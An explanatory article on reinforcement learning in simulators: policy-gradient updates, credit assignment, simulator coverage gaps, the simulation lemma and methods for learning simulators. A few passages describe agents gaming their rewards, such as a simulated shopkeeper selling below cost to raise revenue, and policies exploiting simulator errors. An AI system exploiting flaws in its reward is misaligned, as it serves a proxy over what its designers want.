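# Reinforcement learning in simulators for strategic planning, and the limits of what simulators cover

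## How an agent learns to plan from simulated outcomes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the consequences of its own actions, without being shown the right move. It tries an action, receives a number that measures how well things went, and comes to favour actions that earn higher numbers. This usually takes an enormous amount of practice, so researchers let the program practise in a simulator, a second program that takes a situation and an action and returns what happens next. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) lists several of the method's successes, including mastering chess, Go and shogi and beating expert humans at poker, StarCraft and Diplomacy.

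Board games suit this kind of training unusually well because a program can reproduce their rules exactly. Simulators of markets, wars or city traffic leave out some of what matters and get other parts wrong, so a strategy that wins in the simulator may fail outside it. The learning process helps explain how these failures arise and why more practice does not always fix them.

### The loop of action and reward

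The learning program is called the agent. At every step, the agent observes all or part of the situation and chooses an action. The simulator works out the next situation and returns a reward, a single number that may well be zero. The agent then observes the new situation, and the loop repeats. One complete attempt, such as a game of chess or a simulated year of running a shop, is called an episode. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. In modern systems, the policy is usually a neural network, and it usually outputs probabilities (70% for one action, 30% for another) instead of a fixed choice.

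Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard mathematical form of the loop, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, the probabilities of what follows each action in each situation, a reward for each pairing of situation and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where

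return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor looks like a technicality but matters a good deal for planning. With γ at 0.99, a reward 200 steps away counts for about 13% of its face value; with γ at 0.999 it counts for about 82%. A designer who picks γ is also deciding how far ahead the agent plans.

The value of a situation is the return the agent can expect from then on if it keeps its current policy. In a game where a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, with no discounting, value is the chance of winning. If a chess position has a value of 0.8, the agent can expect to win four out of five games from there. The same position would have a lower value for a weaker agent.

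### What makes planning strategic

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) treats the field as a framework for sequential decisions under uncertainty, delayed consequences, constraints and limited information. Strategic planning combines these difficulties. A strategic plan runs over many steps, and its results come late. For example, a retailer that opens a shop in a new town may wait years to find out whether that was wise. Important facts, such as an opponent's cards or a rival's cash reserves, are also hidden. The agent therefore can't determine its situation from a single observation, and its policy has to use the history of what it has seen and done.

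In a strategic problem, other actors also respond to the agent. A rival retailer cuts its prices when the agent does, and may respond differently once it notices the pattern, whereas the weather does not react to a program that controls a building's heating. A simulator for a strategic problem therefore has to include the other side's behaviour. For board games, developers can use self-play, which trains the agent against copies or earlier versions of itself. This works because the rules limit what any opponent can do, and an opponent that improves along with the agent keeps finding weaknesses in its play. A market has no rulebook that lists a rival firm's possible moves, so whoever builds the simulator has to supply the rival's behaviour from data or guesswork.

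### One update, worked through

Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises its expected reward. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) presented the classic version, REINFORCE. Its simplest case can be written in a few lines.

Suppose the agent chooses once between plan A and plan B, and then wins (reward 1) or loses (reward 0). A single number, its preference w, governs the choice: the probability of A is 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). A preference of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and a positive preference favours A. After each episode the preference changes by

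learning rate × (reward − baseline) × (action − probability of A)

where the action counts as 1 for plan A and 0 for plan B. The learning rate sets the size of the step. The baseline is a figure for the reward the agent expected, so that only the surprise counts.

Let the learning rate be 1 and the baseline 0.5. The agent picks A and wins. Its preference rises by 1 × (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, and the probability of A becomes 1/(1 + e⁻⁰·²⁵), or about 0.56. Had it picked A and lost, the preference would have fallen by 0.25 and the probability to about 0.44. The full set of cases, starting each time from 0.5, looks like this:

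| Plan chosen | Result | Change in preference for A | New probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | win | +0.25 | 0.56 |
| A | loss | −0.25 | 0.44 |
| B | win | −0.25 | 0.44 |
| B | loss | +0.25 | 0.56 |

The update doesn't depend on why A won, so the agent becomes more likely to choose A even if A is a poor plan that got lucky. Only further episodes can correct that. Suppose A wins 70% of the time and B wins 40%. Then 65% of updates push towards A and 35% push towards B, for an average push of 0.075 towards A. This average equals the slope of the agent's expected reward with respect to its preference. Williams proved more generally that updates of this kind can individually go in any direction, but on average they move in a direction that increases expected reward.

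The baseline does not change the average push. For this to hold, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states that the baseline must not depend on the action taken. Without the baseline, the mean push in this example is still 0.075, but the variance of the updates more than doubles, from about 0.057 to about 0.132. The baseline also means that a good result can count against the plan that produced it. If the agent expected a profit of 10 and made 6, *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) explains that the chosen action was disadvantageous and its probability should fall. A running average of past rewards can serve as a baseline, though Williams noted that his analysis gave no grounds for preferring one baseline to another.

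### Sharing one result among hundreds of actions

Real plans contain more than one decision. Pure outcome feedback trains a long plan by rewarding the agent only for how the episode ends, such as with a win or a profit, and not for the steps along the way. Williams extended his rule to this case. At the end of the episode, the agent adds up the terms for all its steps and multiplies the sum by the same (reward − baseline). Every move the agent made therefore becomes more probable after a win and less probable after a loss, regardless of whether the move was good.

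Blunders turn up more often in losses, so this problem corrects itself over enough games, but the number needed can be very large. Suppose that in a game of 200 moves, choosing well between two options on one move raises the chance of winning from 49.5% to 50.5%. The final result then pushes the preference the right way in 50.5% of games and the wrong way in 49.5%. With the same learning rate and baseline as before, each push has a size of 0.25 and the average push is 0.0025. If the policy stays fixed during these games, this choice would need about 40,000 of them for the average push to be two standard errors above zero, whereas the average push towards plan A in the earlier example needs only a few dozen episodes.

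Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of the many actions in an episode caused its outcome. Pignatelli and colleagues trace it back to a 1961 paper by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky and describe several things that make it hard. One is delay. In a standard test, the agent must pick up a key early on and use it much later to open a door with a reward behind it, and picking up the key doesn't help unless the rest of the plan follows. Another is that in some problems hardly any action affects the result, because chance dominates or because success depends on a few rare situations. Credit can also be spread too thin when so many different routes lead to success that no single decision was necessary. The survey adds that many methods assume the actions closest in time to a reward caused it, even when the decision that mattered came long before.

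Value estimates help an agent assign credit to its moves. In the version of REINFORCE in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent plays an episode and then reviews each step. It subtracts the estimated value of its situation at that step from the reward it earned from then on, and uses the difference to correct the value estimate and update the policy. If a win counts as 1, a move that leads to a win gets a credit of 0.05 when the position was valued at 0.95, and 0.8 when it was valued at 0.2.

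The agent can also learn from a move before the episode ends. It compares the estimated value just before the move with the reward plus the discounted value just after it. If a chess position was worth 0.60 and is worth 0.45 after the agent's move and the opponent's reply, the agent immediately assigns that move a penalty of 0.15, whatever happens forty moves later. Pignatelli and colleagues note that these updates vary less but inherit the errors of the value estimate. If the network overrates having more pieces than the opponent, every move that wins a piece may get too much credit.

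A designer can go further and reward progress directly, with points for a captured piece, for ground taken, or for each week's revenue. These step-by-step rewards arrive promptly and attach to the right part of the plan. But the agent then maximises the points rather than the progress they were meant to measure. A simulated shopkeeper rewarded for weekly revenue may well learn to sell everything below cost, because that brings in a great deal of revenue. Jeen notes that reinforcement-learning agents find and exploit such weaknesses in their training environments.

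For chess, this is an argument for rewarding only the win, which is what the players want. The argument applies less well to business or war. Profit at the end of a simulated year is outcome feedback, but it still gives the shopkeeper a reason to run down the stock and stop maintaining the building in December. When the real goal has no natural end point, someone has to choose when to end the simulation and what to measure, and the final reward can then be as flawed a proxy as any intermediate reward.

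### Finding a success in the first place

Credit assignment cannot identify which actions led to success until the agent has succeeded at least once, and it may not succeed by chance. The agent therefore has to explore, which means trying actions that do not currently look best to find out where they lead. In the simplest methods, exploration comes from the randomness of the policy itself. This is often enough when many plans succeed to some degree, but it fails when very few do.

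If a task has 20 two-way choices in a row and only one sequence earns a reward, an agent that chooses at random will succeed about once in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, attempts. With ten more choices, fewer than one in a billion attempts would succeed on average. The agent learns almost nothing from its failures, because a sequence with 19 correct choices earns the same zero as a sequence with none.

If the agent can tell after each choice whether it was correct, and can resume from the last correct point, each choice takes two tries on average and the whole sequence takes about 40 steps. Most of that reduction comes from recognising correct choices. An agent that could recognise them but had to restart from the beginning after each mistake would need about 21 attempts on average (20 that end in a mistake and one that succeeds), or about 230 steps in total. An agent that could resume from any point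 but could not recognise correct choices would not know where to resume. Much of the work on exploration in game-playing systems consists of finding a usable substitute for that recognition.

A single win can improve an agent's odds considerably if the agent makes full use of it. An agent that almost never wins has a baseline close to zero, so with a learning rate of 1 and a separate preference for each of the 20 choices, one win moves every preference by 0.5. This raises the probability of each correct choice from 0.5 to about 0.62, and the chance of winning the next attempt from one in a million to about one in 13,000. Once each correct choice has a probability of 0.9, the agent wins roughly one attempt in eight. This is why learning curves in such tasks often stay flat for a very long time and then rise steeply.

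In practice, agents often fail to make full use of the few successes they find. Pignatelli and colleagues cite several studies in which widely used algorithms (A2C, DQN and PPO) struggled to extract a reliable signal from a handful of isolated successes, and improved when the researchers replayed those successes more often. They write that it is still unknown how many successes a method needs before it starts to converge on a good policy. They also report that common algorithms tend to stop exploring once they have found a few good routes, and that the resulting policies show little variety and cope badly when the environment changes. An agent can therefore be excellent at carrying out the plan it found while having almost no experience of anything else.

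### Why the practice happens in simulators

According to Jeen, an agent typically needs billions of interactions to learn a hard problem, which would take hundreds of years to collect in the physical world. Strategic decisions would take even longer, since a billion pricing decisions at one a day would take about 2.7 million years. A simulator runs as fast as the computers allow, and many copies can run at once.

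Speed is the main reason to train an agent in a simulator, but safety and repeatability also matter. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, so it would be dangerous to let it run a real company or drive a real car while it learns. In a simulator, a bankruptcy wastes only computing time. A simulator can also return to exactly the same starting point as often as needed. A real retailer can't rerun a Christmas season to see what would have happened at a different price, but a simulator can replay the season a thousand times at each of two prices, with the same weather and customers, so that the difference in profit comes from the price. This makes credit assignment much easier. Returning to an earlier point also lets the agent in the 20-choice task resume from its last correct step.

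Jeen distinguishes simulators that engineers build from known laws, which can be perfect for practical purposes, from those that a neural network learns from recorded data. The rules of Space Invaders are known because people wrote them. Physicists know the equations for the plasma in a fusion reactor, though an engineer can still need months or years to make a simulator match a particular installation. For most real problems no such equations exist, so Jeen proposes learning the simulator from data instead. He gives two reasons why learned simulators will contain errors. A complex problem has far more possible behaviours than any dataset can contain, so the network has to extrapolate to the rest. And a network with a finite number of parameters is only approximately right, even for the behaviours in the dataset.

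### Three gaps in coverage

Coverage here means the extent to which the simulator correctly represents the situations a policy will meet in use and the policy visits them in training. It can fail in three ways, each needing a different remedy. Someone who learns to drive on a home computer and then takes out a real car can illustrate them.

An omission is something that affects outcomes in the real world but is missing from the simulator. If the driving program contains no cyclists, the learner will never acquire the habit of checking for bicycles before turning, however long the practice continues.

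A simulator error is a wrong prediction about a situation that the simulator does represent. Suppose a driving simulator includes rain but gives wet roads as much grip as dry ones. A learner that practises braking in this rain will learn a stopping distance that is too short for real wet roads. More practice makes this worse because it reinforces the wrong distance.

An unvisited situation is one that the simulator could produce correctly but that training rarely or never reached. For example, a driving simulator may model roundabouts well, but the learner never encounters them because it always takes the motorway. More practice does help in this case, provided it differs from the earlier practice.

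The same distinctions apply to a retailer's pricing simulator. It may not let a rival copy a product (an omission). It may simulate the rival's price cuts but delay them by a month, when the real rival reacts within a day (a simulator error). Or it may model recessions well, but every training episode happened to start in a good year (an unvisited situation). Any of these can produce a policy that scores well in training and loses money in the shops. Before using the policy, the retailer could discover the lack of recessions by checking a log of the training episodes, and the delayed price cuts by checking records of the rival's past reactions. The missing product copies are harder to catch because somebody first has to think of them, and comparing only the quantities already in the simulator may not reveal them.

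The last two gaps are easy to confuse when the simulator is learned. If the recorded data contain no recession, the simulator will still return a prediction when the agent reaches one, and the prediction may be badly wrong. This counts as a simulator error even though it comes from missing data, because "unvisited" refers to what the policy practised on, not to the data used to build the simulator.

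The gaps also interact, which makes them hard to close one at a time. Wider exploration lets the agent learn from situations it hadn't visited, but it also leads the agent into situations that the simulator models wrongly. Some of these errors favour the agent, such as a simulated customer who never complains or a rival who never notices a price cut. The update rule raises the probability of actions that led to a reward, even if the reward depends on such an error and wouldn't occur in the real world. When a policy scores well because it relies on favourable errors, this is called simulator exploitation. The policy's score doesn't reveal the problem because it comes from the same simulator.

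## What theory says about simulator error and coverage

The basic theoretical result on simulator error is the simulation lemma, which uses the simulator's error at a single step to bound how far a policy's real score over a whole episode can differ from its score in the simulator. The lemma goes back to *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002), which presented algorithms that provably learn near-optimal behaviour in a number of actions that grows only polynomially with the number of situations and the planning horizon. An agent using these algorithms builds a model of its surroundings as it acts. As Lobel and Parr (2024) explain in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, the lemma relates the error in a policy's estimated value to how often the agent has visited each situation.

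### From a wrong step to a wrong score

Ahmed and Khalil (2026), in *Memphis*, state a version of the lemma for episodes of fixed length, which they use to analyse a simulated lamp-building project. They treat the whole history of an episode as the situation, so their version still applies when a rival's cards or cash reserves stay hidden. For any policy,

|real score − simulated score| ≤ maximum score × (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_H)

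Here H is the number of steps, scores run from zero to the maximum, and e₁, e₂ and so on are the expected one-step errors. The one-step error in a situation is the largest difference between any next-step event's probability in the simulator and its probability in reality. If a rival matches a price cut with probability 0.5 in reality and 0.3 in the simulator, and otherwise does nothing, the one-step error is 0.2.

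The expectation averages over the situations that this policy reaches in the real world. An error of 0.5 therefore adds the full 0.5 to the sum if it occurs at a step that every episode passes through, but only 0.005 if it occurs in a situation that one episode in a hundred reaches.

To prove the lemma, we run the real world and the simulator side by side with the same policy and starting situation, and link their random draws so that their outcomes match as often as the probabilities allow. For the rival, we draw one number between 0 and 1 and use it in both worlds. If the number is below 0.3, the rival matches the price cut in both. If it is between 0.3 and 0.5, the rival matches the cut only in the real world, and if it is above 0.5, the rival does nothing in either. The two runs therefore diverge at this step with probability 0.2, which is the one-step error. The chance that they diverge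 at some point in the episode is at most the sum of the chances at each step. Their scores can differ only if they diverge, and then by at most the maximum score. Multiplying the bound on the chance of divergence by the maximum score gives the lemma.

With 100 steps and an error of 0.001 per step, the errors sum to 0.1, so the real and simulated scores differ by at most 10% of the maximum. With an error of 0.01 per step, the sum is 1, and the lemma does not rule out a policy scoring the maximum in the simulator and zero in the real world.

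Lobel and Parr improve on this when the error is small everywhere. If it is at most 0.01 in every situation, the two runs are still identical after 100 steps with probability at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, which limits the gap to about 63% of the maximum. An average error of 0.01 does not guarantee this limit, because a simulator can have that average while being perfect at 99 steps and completely wrong at one that every episode passes through.

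The gap between a policy's value in the simulator and its real value can grow as planning looks further ahead. Lobel and Parr compare the traditional bound on this gap with their own in the discounted setting, where γ sets how much later rewards count. Suppose the simulator gets the rewards right and has a one-step error of 0.01 everywhere. With γ at 0.99, the traditional bound allows a gap of 99% of the maximum value, and theirs allows about 50%. With γ at 0.999, the traditional bound is about ten times the maximum, so it no longer limits the gap, while theirs is about 91%.

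They also show that their bound is the best possible without extra assumptions, by constructing a case that reaches it. One world gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. The other is the same, except that each step has a small chance of leading to a state where the reward is 0 from then on. That chance acts like a heavier discount on future rewards, and its effect grows with the length of the plan.

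Most divergences between simulator and reality do less damage than the lemma assumes. A rival's price cut that arrives a day late may barely change the year's profit, but the lemma counts all profit for the rest of the year as lost. It is therefore more useful for identifying which errors could matter than for predicting the size of a real failure. Applying it also requires the one-step errors, and measuring those takes real-world data.

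The lemma accounts for two of the three gaps in coverage. Simulator errors and omissions both enter the sum directly. For example, if a real flood has a 5% chance of blocking the road and the simulator has no floods, the one-step error is at least 0.05. The lemma doesn't account for unvisited situations, because it compares the same policy in the real world and in the simulator. A policy that never practised for a recession can do equally badly in a real recession and a perfectly simulated one.

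### What a trained policy stands to lose

The lemma applies to a given policy, whereas training chooses a policy because it scores well in the simulator. Lobel and Parr bound the resulting loss by comparing the trained policy with the policy that would do best in the real world. A fully trained policy scores at least as well in the simulator as that best policy, so it can do worse in reality only if the simulator scores the trained policy too high, the best one too low, or both. The loss is at most the sum of those two errors. If each error is at most 10% of the maximum score, the trained policy loses at most 20% of the maximum score.

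The simulator therefore has to be accurate both in the situations the trained policy reaches and in those the best policy would have reached. A company that adopts a plan the simulator overrated will discover the error when the plan disappoints, but it may never discover that a plan was underrated, because neither the agent nor the company tries that plan.

Overrated plans are the more common worry because training selects for them. For example, suppose a delivery company's drivers can take a safe road or a ford, a shallow river crossing. The safe road is worth 0.8 in both the simulator and reality. The simulator leaves out floods, so the ford is worth 0.9 in the simulator but only 0.4 in reality.

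The company checks the simulator against its trip records. Its drivers used the ford on 1% of trips, so the average error in value is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, and the simulator looks very accurate. The company then trains a policy in the simulator, and the policy learns to use the ford every time because the simulator values the ford at 0.9 a trip and the safe road at 0.8. In reality the policy earns 0.4 a trip, which is 0.5 less than the simulator predicted and 0.4 less than the safe road would have earned. The average error of 0.005 was correct only for the old drivers' mix of routes, which the trained policy doesn't follow.

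This can happen without any single large mistake. Suppose the company knows the safe road well, and the map also shows 100 little-used tracks that are each really worth 0.6. The simulator's value for each track has an independent random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. Any one track has about a 2% chance of looking better than the road, but there is a 90% chance that at least one of them does. The highest simulated value among the tracks is about 0.85 on average. When a track looks better than the road, the agent picks it and really gets 0.2 less than the road would have given, even though the simulator is unbiased. This becomes more likely as the number of options grows, and a strategic agent has an enormous number of them.

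### How much the data must cover

The ford example suggests that the test data must include enough of whatever the trained policy will do. Researchers in batch reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of records, call this condition concentrability. Ahmed and Khalil cite a 2019 paper by Chen and Jiang for the idea and describe it as a requirement that covers every policy under consideration.

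Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, write the condition with a constant κ. For every situation and action, and for every policy of interest,

frequency under the policy ≤ κ × frequency in the data

If this holds, the average error under any of these policies is at most κ times the average error in the data. The ford's frequency is 100% under the trained policy and 1% in the data, so κ is at least 100. Even if κ is only 100, an average error of 0.005 in the data guarantees only that the error under the trained policy is at most 0.5, which is what it was.

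Over a long plan, κ can become very large. In the earlier task with 20 two-way choices, only one sequence earns a reward. If the data come from random choices, the last correct choice appears in one record out of 2²⁰, so κ is more than a million for a policy that has learned the sequence. Guaranteeing an error below 0.1 would require an average error on the data below about one ten-millionth. Dann and colleagues call κ the critical bottleneck in all their guarantees, and note that a guarantee is void if the data don't cover the situations a policy will visit.

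Even a low κ can mislead when the records omit something important. Suppose half the company's trips used the ford, but every ford crossing took place in a dry August. If the records don't include the season or the water level, κ is only 2 and the measured error is close to zero. Drivers who use the ford in March face different conditions, but their trips look the same in the data. Concentrability therefore protects against rare situations only when the records distinguish them from common ones.

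### What a simulator ought to get right

No simulator is accurate everywhere, so builders have to choose which kind of accuracy to aim for. Dann and colleagues rank four criteria from strongest to weakest.

The most demanding requirement is that, for every policy, complete sequences of situations and actions (episodes) have nearly the same probabilities in the simulator as in reality. This is the ideal behind the phrase "digital twin". A simulator that met it would suit any goal, because any reward computed from an episode would be accurate. The requirement is infeasible when the number of possible situations is very large.

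A less demanding criterion requires accurate one-step predictions only in the situations that relevant policies visit. It is less demanding because it ignores all other situations, not because it looks at single steps, since one-step predictions that were accurate everywhere would make whole episodes match too.

The next criterion concerns only scores: every policy of interest should have nearly the same value in the simulator as in reality. Dann and colleagues illustrate the difference with a television that shows random static in the background. A simulator that omits the static fails to reproduce real episodes but gets the value of every policy right. A simulated shop could also omit the colour of customers' coats if it doesn't sell coats.

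The weakest criterion requires only that the simulator get the best achievable value right. This is of little use for choosing a strategy, because the simulator can assign that value to the wrong one. If it valued the ford at 0.8 and the safe road at 0.3, its best value would be correct, but every driver who relied on it would choose the ford even though the safe road is better.

Dann and colleagues recommend a compromise between the second and third criteria. They would measure one-step errors, weight them more heavily in the states that relevant policies visit, and pay most attention to errors that affect value. This requires much less than a digital twin, but it depends on knowing which policies are relevant before the simulator is finished.

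### Making the simulator face its worst case

The usual way to train a learned simulator is to make the recorded events as probable as possible. This rewards average accuracy, which the ford's 1% of trips barely affects. Dann and colleagues propose a contest instead. One player picks the policy whose simulated value is furthest from its real value, and the other adjusts the simulator to shrink that difference:

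minimise over simulators, maximise over policies: |real value − simulated value|

In the delivery example, the first player would always choose the ford, which exposes an error of 0.5. The second player would have to correct that error, even if the ford rarely appeared in the records.

They also give a mathematical reason to doubt the usual training method. In their example, a learner repeatedly forecasts a probability that is usually 1/4 and occasionally 3/4. The usual method settles near the mean of the values it has seen, but the median, 1/4, gives the smallest absolute error. Halving the learner's excess error in this example takes about 16 times as many rounds with the usual method and about four times as many with a method that targets absolute error. The disadvantage disappears if all the data come from one fixed distribution, so it matters most when the policy keeps changing which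 situations the simulator has to predict.

Searching over every possible policy is impractical, so Dann and colleagues turn the search into an ordinary reinforcement-learning task, the Error-MDP. The agent moves through the real environment, and its reward at each step is the simulator's prediction error. By learning to maximise this reward, the agent learns to find where the simulator is wrong.

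They measure the error with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far probability has to move to turn the predicted outcome into the real one. This takes the size of a miss into account, whereas the one-step error in the lemma treats any two different outcomes as completely different when both are certain. If the true figure is 100 sales, a forecast of 101 has the same one-step error as a forecast of 1,000.

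The resulting algorithm repeats a cycle. The policy collects real data, and a second neural network, the critic, learns to tell real outcomes from simulated ones. The algorithm then adjusts the simulator to make the two harder to tell apart. Finally, the policy learns to go where the critic can still tell them apart, so that it collects the next batch of real data there.

The theorem that Dann and colleagues prove links the two problems in only one direction, although they call the link a duality. If values change smoothly from one situation to the next, a policy whose real and simulated values differ greatly must also collect a lot of prediction error. But a policy can also collect a lot of error that makes no difference to its value, for instance by watching the television static. Similarly, the flailing of a robot that has fallen over is hard to predict and irrelevant to walking. For this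 reason, the practical version of their method also rewards the agent for doing its task, which keeps it near situations that a competent policy would meet.

### The evidence from navigation and control tasks

Their first experiment illustrates the search for errors. An agent has to cross a square from left to right through a gap in a wall that divides the square in half. The gap is a tenth of the square's height, and wind in and in front of it pushes the agent down at half the agent's top vertical speed. Random practice data contained few examples from the gap, so the initial simulator predicted the wind badly. The critic identified the wall and the gap as the places with the largest errors, the next rounds of data collection concentrated there, and the final simulator predicted the downward push. Dann and colleagues show this in plots but give no error figures, so the experiment shows that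 the mechanism can work but not how well it works.

They measured errors on five simulated control tasks, in which a program applies forces to pendulums, jointed arms and simple walking or swimming bodies. The initial data contained too few examples of abrupt changes in motion, such as when a foot hits the ground or a joint reaches its limit. They compared a simulator trained in the usual way on those data with one trained with their algorithm. The table gives the typical size of the prediction errors (root mean square).

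| Task | Hard regions, usual training | Hard regions, new method | All regions, usual training | All regions, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.178 | 0.081 | 0.055 | 0.076 |
| Reacher | 0.154 | 0.100 | 0.108 | 0.080 |
| Hopper | 0.140 | 0.075 | 0.100 | 0.068 |
| Swimmer | 0.383 | 0.205 | 0.282 | 0.184 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.235 | 0.135 | 0.232 | 0.134 |

Errors in the hard regions were 1.55 to 2.2 times as large with usual training as with the new method. The trade-off was clearest for the pendulum, where error in the hard regions fell by more than half while overall error rose. However, the comparison favours the new method because the new method used fresh data from the hard regions, while usual training had only the initial biased data. The new data would probably have produced some of the gain under any training method.

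A follow-up on the Hopper task suggests that the search for errors works better with a tighter limit on the weight given to difficult examples. When the algorithm could give them up to ten times the normal weight, the error in the hard regions was 0.119 and varied a good deal between runs. With a limit of three times, the error was 0.077 and varied much less.

The last experiment comes closest to what a planner needs. Dann and colleagues used each method to collect a million steps of data from the target environment, then trained a new policy entirely inside the resulting simulator and tested it in the target environment. Policies from the new method's simulator scored close to the best possible in all four tasks (balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up, controlling a pendulum and reaching with an arm). The baseline's data came from an agent that pursued only the task's reward, and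 policies trained in its simulator failed in three of the four tasks.

Dann and colleagues used the critic to guide data collection, but trained the final simulator as a separate model on the collected data, with an ordinary prediction loss. The advantage therefore seems to come mostly from which situations the data covered. Similarly, in the ford example, a few hundred more river crossings spread over the year would have helped more than a better way of fitting the old records.

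The target environments in these experiments were themselves physics simulators, so the results can't show how well the method handles things that no program contains. The method also needs a lot of practice in the target environment. A million steps, or 5,000 episodes of 200 steps each, is easy to run in a physics simulator but impossible for a retailer who changes prices once a day. Some of that practice would also involve deliberately taking actions whose results nobody can predict, which would be hard to recommend to a retailer and even harder to recommend to a general.

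### Two worlds that look the same in training

Without real data, no training method can remove the limit that a simulator's omissions impose. Suppose the delivery company's simulator contains only dry days, which is consistent with two possible worlds. In one, the ford stays passable after rain and is worth 0.9 over the year. In the other, it floods and is worth 0.4. The safe road is worth 0.8 in both. The two worlds are identical on dry days, so they produce the same simulator, training episodes and rewards. Any training method must therefore produce the same policy for both, or the same probabilities of each policy if the method involves chance.

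Let p be the probability that the resulting policy uses the ford. In the dry-proof world the company should always use the ford, so its average loss is 0.1 × (1 − p). In the flooding world it should never use the ford, so its average loss is 0.4 × p. The larger of the two losses is smallest at p = 0.2, where both equal 0.08. Any method that lowers the loss below 0.08 in one world raises it above 0.08 in the other. More episodes, a larger network or wider exploration of the simulator would not change this.

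Only information from outside the simulator can help. It may be an assumption about the chance that the ford floods. If the company judges that chance to be below one in five, the ford is the better choice, and otherwise the safe road is. The information may also be data, such as a year of trip records. Even if nobody recorded the water level, these would show that the ford is worth 0.4 on average. A simulator fitted to them would lead drivers back to the safe road, but it couldn't show that the ford is fine in August.

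### Whether assumptions can fill the gap

The two-worlds argument assumes that anything can happen outside the simulator's reach. Real worlds are usually more orderly. Someone who has learned to brake from 50 and 60 kilometres an hour can reasonably expect to manage at 55, because stopping distance changes smoothly with speed. If the worlds a policy may meet share this kind of structure, experience in one part of them carries over to another.

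Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use assumptions of this kind to bound the part of a policy's shortfall that comes from differences between training and use. They assume that values and transitions change smoothly from one situation to the next. One term in the bound grows with the difference between the starting situations, and would cover the retailer whose training episodes all began in good years. The other grows with the difference in behavior between the training environment and the environment where the policy is used. The first term also grows in proportion to the length of the episode, and the second with the square of that length.

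Qian and colleagues also tested their predictions in two small grid games, Taxi and Cliff Walking. As they expected, differences between training and use hurt performance. Domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings between episodes so that the policy must work across a range of them, improved performance.

The assumption of smoothness, that small changes in conditions produce small changes in outcome, is sound for braking but poor for driving through a river. A car can drive through 20 centimetres of water but may float away in 60. Strategic problems have many such thresholds. For example, a firm can keep paying its debts up to the point where it defaults, and an ally may tolerate several provocations and then leave.

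Dann and colleagues give a quite strict condition that guarantees smooth values. Small differences between situations, including those that arise through the policy's own reactions, must not grow faster at each step than discounting shrinks them. With γ at 0.99, they can grow by at most about 1% per step. Values can be smooth even when this condition fails, but then the company needs another reason to believe that they are. A bound of this type also depends on the distance between the training world and the real one, which the company can't know from the simulator alone.

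### Whether an agent can find out as it goes

The two-worlds argument also assumes that the policy is fixed before it is used in the real world. An agent that can learn during use may discover which world it is in. Ghosh and colleagues formalized this idea in 2021 as the epistemic POMDP. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't observe everything that matters. They argue that limited training creates such a problem even when the agent can see everything around it, because it still doesn't know which of the worlds compatible with its training it has entered. The best policy takes this uncertainty into account, and may gather information or hedge where a policy for a known world would simply act.

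Trying the ford once can raise the delivery company's expected earnings. Suppose the company will make 50 trips, gives each of the two worlds an even chance, and can tell from a single crossing which one it is in. If it always uses the safe road, it earns 50 × 0.8 = 40. If it tries the ford once and then chooses the better route, it earns 50 × 0.9 = 45 in the world where the ford is better. In the flooding world it earns 0.4 + 49 × 0.8 = 39.6, only 0.4 less than if it had always used the safe road. The average is 42.3.

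The advantage depends on having many trips and surviving the first. For a single trip, the ford is worth 0.65 on average, so the company should take the safe road. If a flood would destroy the company's only van and end the business, trying the ford first would earn 45 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 22.5. Decisions to start a war or bet a firm on a new product seem more like these two cases than like the 50 trips.

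Training also has to reward adaptation. A policy trained only in the flood-free simulator doesn't learn caution at the ford, because caution there never earned a reward. Domain randomisation can reward adaptation by varying the ford's value between episodes. A policy with a memory can then learn to try the ford, look at the result and decide what to do next.

This can work even if the simulator's builder never thought of floods, as long as they considered that a crossing might turn out worse than expected. It is probably the best available answer to the problem of omissions, but it depends on the real surprise resembling one the policy practised for. A retailer's agent that has practised with many patterns of customer demand may still have no useful response when a rival copies its product.

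### Whether errors elsewhere matter

Dann and colleagues argue that a simulator needs to be accurate only in the region that relevant policies reach, and that matching the rest is usually unnecessary and infeasible. The lemma partly supports this, since simulator errors affect a policy only in the situations it visits. For example, an error about a river crossing doesn't affect a driver who never goes near the river.

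However, the simulator also affects where the driver goes. If it overrates a ford, a policy that would otherwise have stayed on the road can learn to take the ford, so an error outside the good region can draw the policy out of that region. The simulator's estimates for bad options can be imprecise, as long as they don't rank those options above the good ones.

One remedy is deliberate pessimism. Dann and colleagues describe methods that penalise the agent for departing from the recorded data. If the company subtracts 0.5 from the ford's value because it has few records of it, the value drops from 0.9 to 0.4 and the policy takes the safe road. As long as each penalty is at least as large as the simulator's overestimate, every policy's real value is at least its adjusted value, so the policy with the highest adjusted value will do at least that well in reality. The company therefore needs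 good data on only one good strategy.

With these penalties, the planner will never discover a ford that really is better than the road. The penalties also usually depend on how thin the data are, so they would fail on the records from the dry August, which contain many crossings, all of them successful.

The case for a simulator that is accurate only in a limited region is even weaker when the policy faces an opponent. Unlike a natural environment, a rival who notices that the policy misjudges some kind of position has a reason to steer the game there. The simulator and the policy therefore also need to be right about positions that two good players would never reach.

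## Experiments in games whose rules are known exactly

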